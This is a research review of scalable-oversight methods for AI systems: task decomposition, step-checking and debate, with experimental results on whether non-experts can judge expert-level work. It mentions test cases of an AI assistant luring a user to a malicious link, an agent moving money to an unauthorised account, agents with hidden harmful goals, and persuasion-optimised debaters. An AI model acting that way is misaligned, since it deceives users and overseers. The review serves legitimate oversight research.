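Some critics think this is the normal situation, based largely on examples from working life. A business owner knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually end up with a better contract, probably because many of the choices that matter come up during drafting, where only the lawyer sees them. People have not found a general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries to look and plenty of money at stake. Similar problems arise in engineering. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm that processes its signal, which nobody who sees only the laser will suggest. Ten people can design a device that none of them could design alone, but they need time to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole, so a hundred people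 with a tenth of the time each could not do it.

The critics accept that many problems can be split into parts, as any assembly line shows. But they argue that a general scheme for overseeing AI has to split nearly every problem, at every level, and that a single part nobody can split or judge may be enough to make the answer unreliable.

Ought tested something close to this with programming puzzles. Each participant worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes, wrote their thoughts in a shared document and handed it to the next person. According to one participant, the document was mostly useless. People spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. There were exceptions. A participant quoted in *Solving math problems by relay* recalls that one puzzle needed a fast test for whether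 a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

Participants in the relay had to find a useful split, do the work and explain it to a stranger. Someone who checks a leaf needs only the competence to judge that one piece, because an AI system that already has a solution can propose the split. The relay is therefore better evidence against iterated amplification, in which a person chooses the subquestions, than against leaf-checking or debate. The laser example is harder to answer, because if the best answer depends on a connection between two parts, people who each see only one part will approve a worse answer, no matter who split the problem.

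Experiments with AI agents provide more systematic evidence about which tasks can be divided. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. A team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into fairly separate questions. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 percent, on a planning game in which each move constrains the next. By their measure, agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their contributions before combining them.

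These results support the critics on planning and the defenders on finance, so any general claim that problems do or don't split is hard to believe. The equal budgets probably exaggerate the losses, though, because a team had to share what the single agent had to itself, and some waste is acceptable in oversight if it makes the answer more reliable. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also measures efficiency, and finds that the returns from adding agents are non-linear and that structured coordination helps to contain the overhead. In both studies agents did the task, and neither tested whether people could judge the pieces.

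### Can anyone test a very large tree?

Defenders of decomposition reply that the stories from offices and the relay, in which a few programmers had ten minutes each, are weak evidence about iterated amplification. It is meant to approximate something far larger than any human organisation. If each member can ask two subquestions, then after about 100 rounds of training the model stands in for a tree of roughly 2¹⁰⁰ members, more than 10³⁰. Because the members would be copies of one model, a protocol worked out with great effort for one copy would serve them all.

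The critics answer that organisations generally get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any failed idea by saying that things might be different at an enormous scale. Taken alone, the defenders' reply is open to the second objection, because people will never be able to run the full tree. Even if all eight billion of us worked on it in ten-minute turns, it would take about three million billion years. The defenders could therefore dismiss any experiment that people can run as too small.

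But the training method never runs the full tree either. It works in rounds, and each round assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does better than a single copy. A small experiment can refute that assumption. If giving one person a few helpers does not improve their answers, a deeper tree has no improvement to build on. Defenders can fairly discount a small trial only if it handicaps the team in a way the real scheme would not, for instance by giving people no time to practise a protocol. To keep this from becoming an excuse, they would have to say beforehand how much time and practice should be enough. One defender did predict that the ten-minute relay would go badly on hard puzzles, and has since said that thirty minutes each would have been much more promising, which another trial could test.

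Large trees are also now feasible if language models do the work. The Towers of Hanoi run had over a million steps, far fewer than 10³⁰ but far more than in any relay. However, Meyerson and colleagues gave every copy the overall strategy and decided in advance that each step would be a single move. Their success shows that models can reliably carry out a very large decomposition, but not that they can find one. The researchers say the method's reach depends on discovering good splits, which they identify as an open question. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals, and they call the results promising.

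Testing the critics' objection would require the same arrangement on less tidy tasks with known answers. The models would find the splits, and the researchers would record accuracy as the tree grew from ten members to a thousand to a million. If accuracy stayed flat or fell throughout, it would be hard to expect a recovery at 10³⁰ members. If accuracy rose, that would answer the doubt about splitting, but people would still need to be able to judge the leaves.

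### Sound parts and an unsound whole

The step-checking model rests on the convenient assumption that every false argument contains a flawed step. This leaves out false arguments whose flaw no one can locate, and arguments whose flaw is in how the steps fit together. In the second case, checkers who judged every step perfectly would still accept a bad conclusion.

In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) explicitly rely on the hypothesis that if the solutions to the parts of a task are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. They call this part-to-complete generalisation. They would train a very capable model to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI, itself trained to follow human values, can solve and judge. The capable model then combines the partial solutions. An automatic check tests whether the result is correct, but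 nobody judges whether it respects human values.

Their example is an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group of friends. One routine asks a person which restaurants they like, another finds a restaurant that everyone likes, and a third books a table. Each routine does what people would want. If the agent asks everyone, finds the overlap and then books, the friends get one table. If it books every restaurant that anyone mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards, four friends who each name three places end up with twelve reservations, and eleven will probably go to waste. A reviewer who looked at the three routines separately would approve them in both cases.

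Mai and colleagues suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold, two of which have clear limits. One is to restrict how the model may combine the parts. In the restaurant example, they would forbid it to put one loop inside another, which rules out booking every choice of every guest. A single loop that books each guest's first choice would still be allowed, so whoever writes the restriction has to anticipate the mistake fairly closely. Another is to have the human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution, which brings back some of the difficulty of judging the whole.

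The remaining suggestion is to avoid making the parts too simple, because simpler parts leave more of the logic in how they combine. This is in tension with the step-checking model, in which finer steps kept the novice from failing. Splitting an argument into sixteen trivial claims may make each claim easy to check but leave all the difficulty in judging whether together they support the conclusion. The best split for a lay overseer is therefore probably coarser than the one whose parts are easiest to check.

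In idealised versions of debate, the claim that the steps together imply the conclusion is one of the steps, so a debater can challenge it and a judge can check it. This works well for a short deduction, and Bowkis and colleagues say that most oversight protocols assume combining is this straightforward. It is harder for evidence like the ten safety papers, which might share an assumption. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are related. Judging whether they jointly support the conclusion may then be no easier than judging the original question.

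Researchers could measure how often sound parts produce an unsound whole. Mai and colleagues propose a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts give feedback only on the parts of an expert-level task. Experts could then judge the finished work. The informative cases would be those in which the non-experts correctly approved every part but the experts rejected the result.

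## Can breaking a task into parts raise non-experts to expert level?

Several groups have given people the parts of a task that was too hard or too long for them as a whole, though nobody seems to have run the exact experiment that Mai and colleagues propose. In one experiment, non-experts with help repaired slightly more programs than experts without it. In another, splitting up the question reduced the share of lay people's answers that were correct from about half to none.

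### One step of an argument at a time

In 2020, Ought tested leaf-checking in nearly its pure form. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using short quotations from the review. A second reader chose quotations that counted against it. The judges never saw the review.

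Ought compared three versions of each case. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. Each judge saw only one step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, as in the step-checking model above.

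| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent, so the judges did learn something from the pieces. They accepted almost no false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones. The average depth-2 case had about four steps, so if mistakes on different steps were independent, the judges must have rejected nearly one in five sound steps.

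Even these modest figures look better than they should, partly because Ought decided how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Each step had several judges, who disagreed widely. The 69 percent comes from a rule that a step failed if roughly the lowest estimate of its chance of being true was below 23 percent. If a step passed when the median estimate was above 75 percent, accuracy would be 55 percent. Ought also says the results do not show whether depth 2 was any better than depth 1. Some depth-2 judges had more text to go on, and the employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, had chosen claims that suited depth 2.

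The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Under a moderately strict rule for accepting claims, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that something the claim depended on lacked evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, and the second reader could not point this out because Ought allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

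These judges lacked only information. The experiment is some evidence that people can judge an argument without seeing all of it. To find out whether breaking a task into parts can make up for missing skill, researchers need a task that the judges lack the skill to do.

### Repairing a program in pieces

Competitive programming is such a task. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs for contest problems. They picked 30 problems on which its program failed at least one hidden test and asked people to repair the programs. Eleven participants were experts who could solve problems rated hard on LeetCode, a practice site, and six of these had won medals in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones.

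Participants sometimes received the program as GPT-4 had written it and sometimes a version divided into smaller functions, each with a description of what it did. Wen and colleagues checked that the divided version gave the same outputs on the tests as the original, so it should have had the same bugs, and any benefit had to come from the layout.

They did not assume that they knew which layouts would help. Instead, they recorded how quickly people repaired programs that several models had divided in different ways, and gave each division a score that they call its assistive value:

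assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose two people have 30 minutes each and start from programs that pass half the tests. One finds the bug after 10 minutes, for a score of 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 25. The other finds it after 25 minutes, for a score of 0.5 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 17.5. The first person's division of the task gets the higher score even though both people finished.

Participants also wrote down what had helped or hindered them. Wen and colleagues used these records to assemble five pairs of divisions, each with a better and a worse example, and put them with comments in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 then criticised its first attempt at dividing a program, revised it, and chose among the revisions.

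Learning from records of actual repairs mattered because people are bad at predicting what will help them. When programmers guessed which of two divisions would lead to a better repair, they were right 49.5 percent of the time, about chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7 percent of the time without examples from the repair records and 78.1 percent with them. One mechanical method, which moved every loop and if-statement into its own function, produced the most pieces and the simplest ones but did not help people much. This fits the suspicion that the best split is coarser than the one with the easiest parts.

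Some of the better decompositions made omissions easier to see. A common bug in these programs is a forgotten special case, such as an input with no items. For a problem about piles, GPT-4 put two special cases into functions called check_zero_piles and check_same_piles. With those two separated from the main calculation, participants quickly realised that a third was missing. Ought's judges had struggled with this kind of error, where everything written is correct but something is missing.

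The main results are for strict accuracy, the share of programs that passed every hidden test after repair:

| Group | Original program | Program divided by the trained method |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% (17 of 30) | 90.0% (27 of 30) |
| Non-experts | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

Dividing the program into parts also made people faster. Non-experts took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get programs to pass 68 percent of the test cases on average. This made them 3.3 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times for experts. Nearly all of the benefit came on problems that took non-experts more than 40 minutes, and dividing the program made little difference on those they could fix in under 25.

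### Who gained more depends on the scale

Each group repaired ten more programs with help, so in percentage points the gains are identical. But there are other reasonable ways to compare them:

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | 33.3 points | 33.3 points | Neither |
| Growth in the number repaired | 59% | 111% | Non-experts |
| Share of failures eliminated | 77% | 48% | Experts |
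| Increase in the odds of success | 6.9 times | 4.0 times | Experts |

The odds here are successes per failure, so the experts' odds rose from 17:13 to 27:3. All four rows come from the same four accuracies. A writer who believes decomposition mainly helps experts could truthfully report that it eliminated three quarters of their failures but less than half of the non-experts'. Someone who believes the opposite could report, just as truthfully, that non-experts more than doubled their success rate while experts improved theirs by about half.

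So whether the benefit in this experiment depended on expertise depends on the scale used. If a faulty program does serious harm, the number of remaining failures matters most, and non-experts left 11 faulty programs where experts left 3. Percentage points are more natural for deciding which group should get the tool, since each group produced ten more working programs with it. Experts also had only 13 programs left to gain and gained 10 of them, so a harder set of problems might have shown the tool widening their lead.

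Whether oversight extends beyond existing experts depends more on how well the non-experts performed with help. They repaired 19 programs, two more than the unaided experts, for a performance gap recovered of 1.25. A difference of two programs in 30 could easily be luck, so the two groups can be considered about level. Decomposition also helped the experts, who were 26.7 percentage points ahead of the non-experts when both had help. Measured against the aided experts, the performance gap recovered was 0.56.

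It is much less clear how far this applies to lay overseers. The non-experts were competent programmers who could read every line. Wen and colleagues did not test beginners or people who could not program, and they did not select problems for the subtle errors that people tend to overlook.

The participants also got a lot of feedback. They had example tests, could write more of their own, and could submit code as they worked. They were done once the program passed all the hidden tests. Nobody had to decide whether a program was correct, which an overseer has to do. An overseer with a complete set of hidden tests would hardly need to read the program.

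A side experiment with language models comes closer to that decision, because the models had to judge whether each program was correct. On one set of problems, dividing the programs into parts raised GPT-4's accuracy from 10.2 to 42.9 percent and the weaker GPT-3.5's from 6.1 to 22.4 percent. Scores this low suggest that most of the programs were faulty and that the models kept accepting them. As in the human experiment, the weaker judge with help beat the stronger judge without it, but here the stronger judge gained twice as many points. Both models are old and a poor substitute for people, but the result hints that equal gains in repairing programs might not mean equal gains in judging them.

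### Handing subtasks to lay people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied people with no particular expertise. Over 420 answered questions unaided, on subjects from graduate science to spotting a deceptive AI assistant. Smaller groups then answered the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, with help from that model. Participants could search the web.

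In the delegation arm, which had 59 participants, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. The participant had to answer every subtask that scored below 0.8 and could override the model on the others. Questions averaged about nine subtasks, of which fewer than two went to the participant. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one, so participants worked only on individual subtasks.

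In the other arm, 46 participants saw the whole question along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, then gave their own answer. The table shows accuracy by majority vote on the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues kept for testing. It combines their three small sets of questions about deception.

| Questions | Number | Unaided | Top two answers shown | Subtasks delegated | GPT-5-mini alone | Subtasks sent to people |
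|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% | 30% | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 56.2% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0% | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 23.9% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 50% | 50% | 8.3% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
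| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 53% | 76% | 0% | 82% | about 5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% | 37.7% | 20.0% |

Delegation made people less accurate overall. Xu and colleagues write that both kinds of help improved human accuracy on these questions, but delegation did so only after a further step that chose between the delegated answer and the model's own.

Most of the rows cover too few questions to support strong conclusions. The gains on FACTS Search (ten points) and Humanity's Last Exam each come from two questions, and the loss on GPQA Diamond comes from five. Only the drop on deception is clearly too large to be chance.

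Delegation raised accuracy on QuALITY by 25 points, but GPT-5-mini had answered the questions itself. Only about one subtask in 200 went to a person, and the resulting accuracy was exactly what the model scored alone. The debate experiments on QuALITY are much better evidence about what people can judge there, because a person makes the final decision.

On FACTS Search, people did nearly half of the subtasks. A typical question might ask for a politician who joined a certain council in the same year as two other events. Someone who knows nothing about the council can still search for each event separately and find its date. Delegation beat both the unaided participants and the model on these questions. In the two successes on Humanity's Last Exam, which concerned one note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of a textile, people also had something definite to search for.

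On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, decomposition succeeded on only one question, about a synthesis in which the chemist adds one reagent after another, so the question was already divided into steps. Several questions required participants to interpret a molecule's spectrum, work out its symmetry and plan how to make it, with each conclusion depending on the others. A lay person given one of those subtasks is as lost as with the whole question. On some questions, the model answered every subtask with confidence of at least 0.9, asked the participant for nothing and reached the wrong answer.

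The fall from 50 percent to 8.3 percent is probably exaggerated, though. The correct answer in this dataset was always the first option, and participants chose the first option 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent on other multiple-choice questions. This would have raised the scores of people who picked an option themselves more than the scores of answers the model put together. But delegation still looks unhelpful here, because the model alone got four of the twelve right and the delegated version got only one.

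### What did the participants see?

Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about an important detail, whether participants saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. They describe a method and interface in which participants see these answers, but when discussing the results they say that participants answered the subtasks without seeing them.

Xu and colleagues use the second version to explain a difference between the two kinds of help. Seeing the model's top two answers raised individual accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be due to chance. Delegation did not show this imbalance. Accuracy with delegation was 35.8 percent on the first group and 20.5 percent on the second. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely too much on a model when they see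 its answers, and less when they work on subtasks without seeing them.

That explanation fails if participants did see the subtask answers. A simpler explanation would work equally well. The person supplied only a fifth of the subtask answers and the model wrote the final answer, so the person's reliance on the model had little opportunity to affect the score.

### Splits that lose the question

The deception questions were about whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question about this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks was about whether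 the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so a participant could have answered every one correctly without helping to answer the original question.

A score of zero is odd on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets about half right. Always answering "no" would score zero only if all 17 conversations were deceptive, but about a third of those in the full datasets were innocent. Perhaps many of the combined answers discussed gardening or spreadsheets and gave no verdict.

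Here decomposition stopped people from doing something they could already do. Unaided participants got nine of these 17 questions right. On a larger sample of conversations with tutors like the gardening one, their majority vote was right 83.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model. Participants who saw the whole conversation and the model's top two answers got 13 of the 17 right.

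GPT-5-mini can split a question faithfully when the question states its own conditions. Reviewers for *FineVerify* (2026) looked at 30 of its splits of compound search questions and found that all 30 preserved the original requirements. If a question asks for a film director who was born in a certain year and won a certain prize, the model only has to copy out those conditions. A question about suspicious behaviour doesn't list what to check, so the model has to work that out, and in these cases it divided up the conversation's topic instead.

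To prevent this, a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had Gemini 3 Flash state the overall objective and explain how each subtask related to it. The 416 raters covered 3,957 items, including 106 transcripts in which AI agents may have been pursuing a hidden harmful goal. On those transcripts, individual raters were right 56.0 percent of the time unaided and 68.6 percent with the subtasks. The zero did not recur, so it was probably a fault of the earlier prompt rather than an effect of splitting any question about deception.

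Across all the items, though, the accuracy of three-rater panels rose only slightly, from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. It rose by 11.5 points on the questions that Gemini answered correctly on its own, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on the ones that Gemini got wrong. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of these differences may come from differences between the people in each condition. Still, a fall of that size is a bad sign for an oversight method, because it occurred on the questions where the model needs correcting.

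One of their examples shows how a split can mislead people even when they can see the overall objective. Raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred, and all three unaided raters chose correctly. The subtasks included judging which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy. Gemini had already answered them, and most of its answers favoured the wrong reply. One subtask established that the two replies shared much of their text, which might have raised doubts about the supposed difference, but the final step didn't use this finding. Each subtask was relevant, but together the answers gave raters Gemini's opinion, and all three raters who saw them chose wrongly.

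### Looking things up and testing them

The successes so far mostly involve parts that people could settle without expert judgement, for example by finding a date or running a piece of code. In the failures, either the parts still required expertise that people lacked, as with the spectra, or they were easy but left out the real question.

However, being able to look something up is less of a safeguard than it sounds. In the follow-up, splitting brought no gain on FACTS questions. Accuracy was 80.4 percent unaided and 76.7 percent with subtasks, which makes the earlier two-question gain look fragile. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain Danish singer and 60 years after a certain Danish producer, without naming either. Gemini's own answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the raters saw only its three subtasks, each of which started from a different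 birth year that the model had filled in and led to a different wrong director. Anyone could have confirmed those birth years, but it was hard to know whose to look up because that depended on the other parts of the question.

A test does better here because it can check how the parts work together. Wen's participants could run the whole program to see whether their repaired functions fitted together, so they did not have to reason about it.

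The same idea can work for people who cannot program. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, recruited 11 non-programmers to decide which of several database queries correctly expressed an English request. The participants never saw the queries. For each request, software looked for a small made-up database on which the candidate queries would return different results, and the participant chose which result was right.

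One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query collects the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, and returns the names on both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the code, even for an expert. But suppose the database contains Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that neither Alice has both pets.

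After each choice, the software gave more weight to the queries that had produced the chosen result and, if the right query was still uncertain, found another database. Each person answered at most three questions per request, and Zhong and colleagues pooled the answers of several people. The top-ranked query was right for 75 percent of the 240 requests, the same rate as the database experts who had originally written queries for them. The first choice of Codex, the model that supplied the candidates, was right 59 percent of the time.

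Of these experiments, this is the clearest case of people without the relevant skill reaching expert level. They did so without learning any of the skill, because the software replaced a question about code with a question about pets. This worked only because the correct query was among the candidates participants could choose from, and because the software could easily run every candidate on an invented example. A non-chemist who wants to know which side of a molecule a reagent approaches from can't run a similar test unless someone carries out the reaction.

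## How did non-experts come close to expert accuracy on stories they had not read?

People can test a database query by running it. For a claim about a story, the closest equivalent is checking a quotation, since software can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the text. Between 2022 and 2024, three teams tried to use quotations and opposing arguments to help people answer questions about stories they had barely seen or not seen at all. The first team found no benefit from the arguments. In the last team's experiment, judges who had not read the stories answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, about the same as a published figure for people who had read them.

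All three teams used QuALITY, mostly its harder questions, which people tend to get wrong when they have only 45 seconds to search the text. They also cut the four answer options to two, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

### Arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of the two answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

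The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, which is too short to read 5,000 words but long enough to search for a name. They rotated through three versions of the task. The ranges below reflect different ways of choosing the wrong answer:

| What judges had besides the story | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 to 70.2% |
| Extracts for both answers | 72.3 to 74.0% |
| Extracts and arguments for both answers | 67.7 to 71.7% |

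The extracts helped, but the arguments seem to have cancelled part of the gain. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments or given up on them as misleading. This may be because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in anyone else's arguments.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals to the opening arguments. They kept the better-performing 16 of 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, with access to the story. Judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with extracts alone, 72.8 percent when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2 percent when they read the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement,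 since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average.

One of the questions shows why the arguments may have added so little. It asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of humans. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters because they wanted their captives undamaged. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story open can search for "bounty hunters" in seconds, and then has little need for either argument.

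The result also depends on what the arguments are compared with. In the first experiment, judges with extracts and arguments did slightly better than judges who had only the story. The arguments failed to help only when compared with extracts chosen by both sides, which was the only comparison in the second experiment. Parrish and colleagues therefore found that written arguments add little for someone who already has the opposing quotations and can search the story. The two later teams compared debate with conditions that gave judges much less.

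### Taking the story away

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the story. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, because debaters could eventually quote the whole story if a debate went on long enough.

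Before reading any arguments, judges almost always put the odds close to 50-50. After a debate they chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Michael and colleagues only introduced consultancy several months into the project, and the group of debaters changed along the way, which somewhat weakens the comparison.

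Judges in consultancies saw more of the story than judges in debates (5.8 percent compared with 3.5 percent) but still did worse. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the passage that matters, and a judge who has not read the story does not know what to ask for. This happened in 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and can quote the missing passage.

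An opponent also lets judges rely on some claims that no quotation could prove, such as the claim that a story never mentions bounty hunters. If the story did mention them, the other debater could quote the line, so their failure to do so is evidence for the claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why debaters needed less quoted text than consultants did.

The researchers also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. There was no real difference in accuracy, with judges right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already used, and it was so bad at deceiving judges that they did better when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. So debate had helped people judge arguments made by other people, but had not yet helped them judge arguments made by an AI system.

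### Debates between AI systems

Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters effective mainly by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that could not see the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In one example, the debater argues that the narrator does not see Gorb, a man posing as an alien to get a job, as a hero. It quotes the narrator calling the scheme clever but refusing to believe it, and points out that the narrator never expresses admiration.

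Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches in green and anything else in yellow. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words per argument, so judges read at most 900 words under either protocol. The limits matter because longer arguments can win for reasons other than quality, as Khan and colleagues found with model judges.

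Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy and 60 percent with only the question and the two answers. The main test used just 47 questions, but accuracy with debate was between 86 and 92 percent in the team's earlier trials, which used other questions, prompts and models.

This helps to explain why the 2022 experiments failed. Michael and colleagues identified three differences between those experiments and their own: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. The debates in the 2024 experiment had a fixed length, and judges did equally well whether or not they could ask questions. Flexible length and questions therefore seem unnecessary, although a third round may have helped. The most likely remaining explanation is that the 2022 judges, who could see the story, already knew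 most of what they could learn from a debate.

Khan and colleagues also found that, with a model as the judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and was highest when they could quote but not argue. Freely written arguments made the wrong answer easier to defend, but the team kept them because they are more natural for people to read. In a survey during the trials, 81 percent of the human judges who responded said they mostly relied on the quotations.

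Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant trend is less convincing because the model judge believed consultants around 90 percent of the time. The debate trend held in a later study with a better-calibrated judge. If it also holds for human judges and much stronger debaters, debate would have a big advantage over asking one system for its answer, because improving the system would make the judge's task easier.

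### How much of the gap did debate close?

Khan and colleagues did not test human judges who had read the stories. As their expert figure they used 89 percent, from Pang and colleagues. With that figure,

performance gap recovered = (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60) = 28 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.97

This suggests that debate was almost as good as reading the story. But the 89 percent comes from a different test:

- The readers chose among four options, while the debate judges chose between two.
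- It is the accuracy of a majority vote among three readers, while the 88 percent is the average for individual judges.
- It covers all the hard questions in a sample of stories, while Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly.

Fewer options and clearer questions would both raise the readers' score. Someone who does not know the answer guesses right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. If every reader either knew the answer or guessed at random, 89 percent on four options would become about 93 percent on two. Michael and colleagues estimated nearly the same ceiling, 92.5 percent, by asking debaters how often the official answer to a question was correct. Khan and colleagues call 89 percent a lower bound.

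The majority vote has the opposite effect, because a single reader would probably score below a majority of three. But the debate judges also did better as a group, reaching 95 percent accuracy or more when Khan and colleagues pooled several judges' answers and weighted them by confidence. If people who had never seen the stories could do that well together, 89 percent is probably too low a ceiling for these questions.

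The table shows how much depends on the expert figure:

| Judges | Unaided | With debate | Expert figure | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| Same judges, ceiling from Michael and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Same judges, perfect score as the ceiling | 60% | 88% | 100% | 70% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | 50% (guessing) | 84% | 92.5% | 80% |
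| Khan and colleagues, model | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |

For the human judges in the 2024 experiment, a figure between 70 and 86 percent is easier to defend than 97 percent. The unaided score is also uncertain, because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions. If the judges would have scored only 50 percent unaided on the main set, the lowest estimate would rise from 70 to 76 percent.

The comparison is cleaner for the model, because Khan and colleagues did test it with the full story. The 62 percent is close to the 60 percent they report for a larger set of 400 questions. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo on 40 questions and got a much higher figure, 94 percent. The judge answered 16 questions correctly unaided, 33 after a debate and 34 after reading the story, so debate recovered 17 of the 18 correct answers lost by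 not reading it. Debate accuracy was only about seven points higher than in the original experiment, but the judge with the story did worse, scoring 85 percent instead of 92.5.

The human result would be much firmer if the same judges had read some of the stories and answered comparable questions. The main reason to be cautious about what the result means is that they were able to read the stories and answer such questions themselves.

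### Non-experts who could read

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the same people were experts on one story and non-experts on the next. A student could debate about a story they had read, then judge a debate about one they had not. Their skill was the same in both roles, and they were non-experts as judges only because they lacked the text.

The judges who reached 88 percent accuracy in the 2024 experiment were also selected and trained, so they did not represent the general public. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers with strong general reasoning skills and trained them on 24 questions with the answers shown. After another 24 questions without answers, they kept 21 people, dropping those who agreed least with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations.

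This way of selecting judges does not need an answer key, so an overseer could use it on questions that nobody can answer yet. Khan and colleagues later found that ranking people by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. But this only works when most judges are right, because if most of them share a misconception, the filter would remove the few who do not.

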